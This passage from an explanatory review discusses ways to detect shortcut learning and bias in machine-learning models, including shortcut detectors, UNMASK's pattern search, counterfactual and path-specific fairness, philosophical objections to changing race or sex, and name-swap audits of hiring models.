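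That decision affects how to interpret their own results. With the original X-rays, models that retained less information about age seemed slightly fairer but were less accurate. Age was a shortcut there only if the loss of accuracy was too small to matter, and the correlation of −0.224 doesn't show whether it was. The calculation accounts for accuracy only by requiring an AUC of at least 0.8, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary.

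Developers should also measure performance in the target population. Models trained on the biased data had a higher AUC than those trained on the original data (0.901 against 0.882), which Brown and colleagues attribute to the extra information in the exaggerated age gap. A developer who went by the higher figure might decide to keep the model's reliance on age, even though the skew in the data made that figure misleading.

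Like Mehta's measure of bias, the definition can also flag an accurate link as a problem. If using the true rates of a disease at each age makes a model only slightly more accurate but causes more false alarms among healthy older patients, the model's reliance on age could count as a shortcut. The test helps show whether a model is unfair because it uses age. To learn whether the link between age and disease fails in the target population, a developer still needs cases from that population.

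### False alarms

A developer might run several tests and see whether they agree. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for this with over 20 methods. It checks whether image embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent images, contain information about a trait such as sex beyond what the diagnosis explains.

The team tested 12 of the detectors on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut, and three detectors reported one every time. The first looks for a direction in the embeddings that separates the groups. The second, SIS, looks for a small part of the input that is enough for a prediction. The third, demographic parity, compares the groups' rates of positive predictions. With 512 numbers per image, two more detectors reported a shortcut every time.

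Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree removed the false alarms. However, four detectors never raised an alarm on any of the artificial data, so fewer than 12 influenced the result. In the main test, with 128 numbers per image, the result depended on five detectors, at least four of which had to agree. The rule also missed weak shortcuts, because only five of the 12 detectors raised an alarm for them.

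On real chest X-rays from CheXpert, six to eight of 13 detectors found encoded information about sex. Without the three that always raise an alarm, the count was three to five of ten. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that such information doesn't prove that a model relies on it or harms anyone. Agreement between detectors doesn't prove this either if they all look for encoding, so an alarm is a reason to run the tests described above.

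### Searching for factors that nobody suspects

Each of these tests needs a target population, since a link can hold in one hospital and fail in another. Most also need a suspected factor. A test at a new site can begin without one, but if performance falls, someone has to propose a factor that explains the drop.

*UNMASK* automates the search for such factors in text classifiers. Its main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never". It writes each pattern as a line of code so that a program can check every example for it. The program keeps patterns that are correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data, which reduces the risk of chance findings. In MNLI, the odds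 of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain "never".

The next stage examines cases where the pattern and the label do not match, such as pairs that contain "never" but no contradiction. If the classifier predicts a contradiction unusually often in these cases, a language model rewrites the sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between them, and a second language model checks the result. If the predicted probability of a contradiction then falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

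The method confirmed nine of ten patterns for the classifier BERT and six for a similar one, RoBERTa, trained on the same data. It confirmed none for classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, so it doesn't find shortcuts in every classifier. The confirmed patterns included reliance on negative words and on words that the two sentences share, both of which researchers already knew about. Finding known problems shows that the search works, but is weaker evidence that it will find unknown ones. The method can only find patterns that a language model generates and can express in a line of code.

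UNMASK also doesn't show that a confirmed pattern is unreliable, because it treats any pattern correlated with a label as potentially spurious. The word "never", for example, may accompany contradictions in ordinary writing too. Testing whether a pattern holds elsewhere requires other data, such as HANS, a test set that includes sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. When the researchers used the confirmed patterns to rebalance part of the training, accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.58 percentage points.

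*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for unexpected associations in models that retrieve images. A program writes a caption for every picture, lists the things mentioned, and checks which ones are more or less common among the top results than in the whole collection. When the researchers searched a collection of faces for "person", one model favoured pictures of smiling people and of Asian women and men. Of 15 associations they could check in a second collection, 14 had the same direction. This is evidence of a lasting tendency in the models, but the researchers leave it to people to judge whether an association is relevant or harmful.

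## Can race or sex be changed in a test while everything else stays the same?

A paired test for bias by race or sex usually changes the name on an application. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes a study in which university staff favoured a job application from "John" over an identical one from "Jennifer". Shukla calls this method counterfactual reasoning, or "holding all factors constant while changing desired attributes".

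A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. "If Jennifer had been a man" could mean that the same résumé arrives under a man's name. It could also mean that Jennifer grew up as a boy, perhaps studied other subjects and took other jobs, and so sends a different résumé. A model can be fair to Jennifer under one comparison and unfair under the other.

### Changing the label or changing the life

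*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group and had everything that group membership affects changed accordingly.

Working this out requires a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what, with an equation for each affected quantity. Take college admissions, where A is an applicant's group, X a test score, U the applicant's preparation, which nobody measures directly, and Y the first-year grade:

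A → X ← U → Y

Group and preparation both affect the score, but only preparation affects the grade. Suppose that members of the majority get coaching that adds 10 points to their scores and teaches them nothing useful for college. Then

X = U + 10A

where A is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and group a, every possible prediction y and every other group a′,

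P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow in A←a′ means "set the group to a′". The calculation has three steps: infer the person's U from their actual data, change the group, and recalculate everything the group affects while keeping U the same. A minority applicant who scored 65 has a U of 65, and would have scored 75 as a member of the majority.

The table applies two admission rules to this applicant. The first admits anyone who scores at least 70. The second subtracts 10 points from majority applicants' scores and admits anyone whose score is then at least 60.

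| Rule | Actual result | Only the recorded group changes | The group and its effects change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar for all | 65, rejected | 65, rejected | 75, admitted |
| Subtract the coaching | 65, admitted | 55, rejected | 65, admitted |

The first rule ignores the label, so it passes a test that changes only the label, even though it isn't counterfactually fair. The second rule is counterfactually fair but fails that test.

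Kusner and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with the same diagram. A regression that uses only the score is unfair by their definition, while one that uses both score and group is fair because it subtracts the group's advantage. Deleting race from the data can therefore introduce the unfairness the developer wanted to avoid. The proof depends on the diagram, however. If discrimination also affected the outcome Y directly, the regression that uses both score and group would include that effect too and no longer be fair.

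They also tried the idea on a survey of 21,790 US law students. They assumed that race and sex affect entrance exam scores and earlier grades, and kept only the part of each that race and sex did not predict. A model that used these remainders to predict first-year grades had a typical error of 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that used the original scores and grades, and 0.873 for one that also used race and sex.

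The loss of accuracy is modest, but the remainders are fair only if the assumed diagram is right. Kusner and colleagues accept that data generally cannot confirm such assumptions, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. A uniform correction can also fail for individuals. Suppose a minority applicant scored 58 but would have scored 15 points more with coaching. The second rule rejects this applicant. As a member of the majority, the same person would have scored 73, or 63 after the subtraction, and been admitted.

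If the two groups in the example are equally well prepared, the second rule admits the same share of each, which is called demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness always implies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any rule that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two are equivalent.

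The first half of Rosenblatt's argument holds for some diagrams but not others. Mitchell and colleagues describe one in which a historical process shapes both a person's race and their family's economic position at birth. Because race does not cause that position in the diagram, a bank could use it and still be counterfactually fair, even if approval rates then differed by race. Parity alone also guarantees little to individuals, since a college could achieve it by admitting the best-prepared half of one group and the worst-prepared half of the other.

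Another criticism of such definitions is that enforcing them can have bad consequences. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that a college bound by any of the common causal definitions will almost always end up with both fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had. One prominent definition would require it to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. These results are a good reason not to impose the definitions as admissions rules, but they matter less to an auditor who only wants to know whether an applicant's group affected a decision.

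### Which effects may a model pass on?

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of race or sex as suspect. Chiappa (2018) relaxes this in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* by checking whether the decision would have been the same if the trait had differed only along the unfair pathways.

Nilforoshan and colleagues give an admissions example with two such pathways:

race → educational opportunities → preparation → test score → decision

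race → educational opportunities → test score → decision

A committee might accept a score gap that comes from better teaching, because prepared students do better at college, but reject one that comes from coaching or a culturally biased test. Suppose 4 of the majority's 10 extra points come from coaching and 6 from better teaching. A majority applicant scores 68 and needs 60 after the committee subtracts the points it objects to. If the committee objects to both sources, it subtracts 10 points and rejects the applicant with 58. If it objects only to coaching, it subtracts 4 and admits the applicant with 64. The choice depends on whether a college should compensate for bad schools, which more data on scores or grades cannot settle.

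Researchers sometimes make this moral choice without presenting it as one. Their standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants got in but only 35 percent of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women more often applied to departments that rejected most people. Suppose a university's mathematics department admits 60 percent of applicants of either sex and its history department admits 20 percent. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to mathematics and the rest apply to history, 52 men and 28 women get in.

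*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, states that the effect of gender through choice of department "is not unfair". Kusner and colleagues agree, provided the choice is regarded as under the applicant's control, but they call this their judgment. Someone could accept the same admissions figures and still disagree, arguing that schools had steered girls away from mathematics or that the university had funded too few places in the subjects women chose.

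Yu, Park and Moon (2026) apply the method to hiring in *PopResume*. They generated 60,884 résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states vary with race and sex roughly as they do in reality. They then separated the effects of race and sex that reach a model's score through education and experience from those that come through names and addresses. In 6 of 120 tests, opposing effects nearly cancelled out, so a comparison of overall scores would have missed them.

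Yu and colleagues also report a "direct" effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the application did not state the person's race or sex. A model can respond only to what an application contains, so this effect must also have come through names or other details. The researchers grouped the values of some variables into broad categories, which may have hidden some of the information in those variables. They treat the pathway through qualifications as potentially lawful and the one through names as unlawful, but acknowledge that whether a pathway is fair is a normative question.

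### Can race or sex vary on its own?

All these methods assume that an analyst can change race or sex separately from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that many of these supposed effects are part of the trait itself.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann start with religion. A causal diagram might have one arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another to "believes in papal infallibility". The mathematics relies on modularity, which means that an analyst can change one arrow without changing the others. But these practices and beliefs help make Catholicism the religion it is. If all Catholics attended a synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. They call this relation constitutive rather than causal, in the same way that hydrogen and oxygen make up water but do not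 cause it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about sex at Berkeley. An analyst may try to separate the effect of sex from the effect of department choice by imagining a world in which women apply to mathematics as often as men. They reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. Sex would be a different social category in the imagined world, so how a college treated women there would not tell us whether it discriminates against them here.

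They also ask why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational, and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to resemble sex discrimination. On this view, a test that removes the social facts about a group also removes what makes discrimination against it distinctively wrong.

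Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that race can vary by itself only if it is a biological trait, a view they say science has abandoned. Some philosophers deny that races exist, and others hold that history and power created them. Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask which facts should stay fixed when race changes. "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" may be true if the imagined Nora attended a different school, but false if she attended the same one.

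These objections are strong against attempts to isolate the effect of race or sex across a whole society, but weaker against claims about particular events. If a teacher puts a child in a lower class because the child is Black, and this later reduces the child's test score, the teacher's decision helped cause the score, even if such treatment is also part of what race means in that society. Kusner and colleagues similarly describe a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible on its own. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can change a single feature of an individual, for example by telling an employer that a candidate is a Catholic who never goes to Mass.

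### Changing what the decision-maker sees

A test can avoid much of this difficulty by changing the decision-maker's information instead of the applicant. Mitchell and colleagues report that some statisticians accept counterfactuals only when they involve well-defined interventions. "If the name on their résumé were atypical among Black people" meets this standard because a researcher can print a different name, whereas "if they had been white" leaves the intervention unspecified.

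Kusner and colleagues describe experiments that change the name on a résumé as changing one aspect of race, its perception. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this description because people do not agree on what they perceive as race. An auditor can still report, without any theory of race, that a model accepted a résumé under one name and rejected it under another. The objection applies when the auditor attributes the difference to perceived race, because that claim depends on what the model inferred from the name.

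The reply is also a large concession, because it sets aside how the applicant's life would have gone with a different race or sex and treats everything that happened before the application as fixed. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) present *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests for AI systems that make hiring, lending and medical decisions. They state that swapping names is not the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues defined, and that *AgentFairBench* does not offer that counterfactual's stronger guarantee.

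Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can accept the experiment too, but they think most people misinterpret it. A name affects a decision because of the social meanings readers attach to it, so the experiment does not isolate race as a trait separate from those meanings.

### What a name conveys

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely signals only one attribute and can mix ancestry or class with wider cultural cues. Morla and colleagues asked models what they inferred from the test names. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the economic status they inferred also varied with race. Morla and colleagues therefore attribute any gap to everything the name conveys, including how familiar it is.

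Names also suggest age, because fashions in names change. An American called Mildred is likely to be older than one called Madison. Yu and colleagues drew first names from US records by sex and year of birth. Keita and colleagues add that names can suggest education, income and citizenship, and that "Mrs." reveals marital status. Gao and colleagues stated the applicant's age on both résumés, which leaves the model less to infer from the name. But a résumé seldom states how wealthy the applicant's parents were, so the model may still infer that from the name.

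A model may also fail to recognise the group a researcher has in mind. Keita and colleagues tested four models on applications that signalled ethnicity through a name and a sentence about affiliations. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5 percent of the time, but the Native American versions only 48 percent of the time and the White versions 8 percent. When they did not identify the intended group, they usually answered that they could not tell. For these models, comparing "White" and "Black" versions therefore often meant comparing an applicant of no particular ethnicity with one they recognised as Black.

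Suppose a researcher chooses names that signal class as well as race, and a model invites these shares of applicants to an interview:

| | Name suggests a richer family | Name suggests a poorer family |
|---|---|---|
| White-coded name | 50% | 46% |
| Black-coded name | 48% | 44% |

An audit comparing White-coded names from the first column with Black-coded names from the second would find a gap of 6 percentage points. The gap would be only 2 points if the names suggested the same class. Researchers can estimate both figures by using many names of each kind, as in the table, although Morla and colleagues think no audit based on names can completely separate the signals of race and class.

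The smaller figure shows whether the model penalises Black applicants beyond the effect of the family wealth it infers for them, but it isn't automatically the right measure of racial bias. If the model associates Black applicants with poverty because the two go together in its training data, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could say that this association is part of how it responds to race. The larger figure might then better describe what happens to applicants whose names signal both race and poverty. An auditor should therefore report which comparison produced the gap.

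### Equal treatment of unequal records

A paired test can detect unequal treatment of people with the same record. Under the spurious-factor definition, it provides evidence that the prediction depends on the factor, which is one condition of bias. Under the social definition, a consistent penalty for names linked to a mistreated group is strong evidence that the model has absorbed prejudice.

The test cannot detect injustice that has already affected people's qualifications. The college that sets the same bar for everyone would pass any test that swapped names, even though its minority applicants lose 10 points because they lack coaching. The bank in the Bank Loan case would also pass, because it treats people with equal credit records equally, regardless of any discrimination that affected those records.

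An audit by Barach shows the same limit with US census data. Barach changed race, sex and age to the values of the favoured groups, and held education, working hours and type of employment fixed as signs of merit. Correcting the decisions that changed under this test brought the groups' rates of favourable decisions much closer together, but a gap remained. Barach attributes this gap to the merit features, which are correlated with the protected characteristics. That correlation could reflect past discrimination, people's own choices or both. Finding out requires studying how people got their qualifications, for example by measuring how much coaching adds to a test score and who can afford it.
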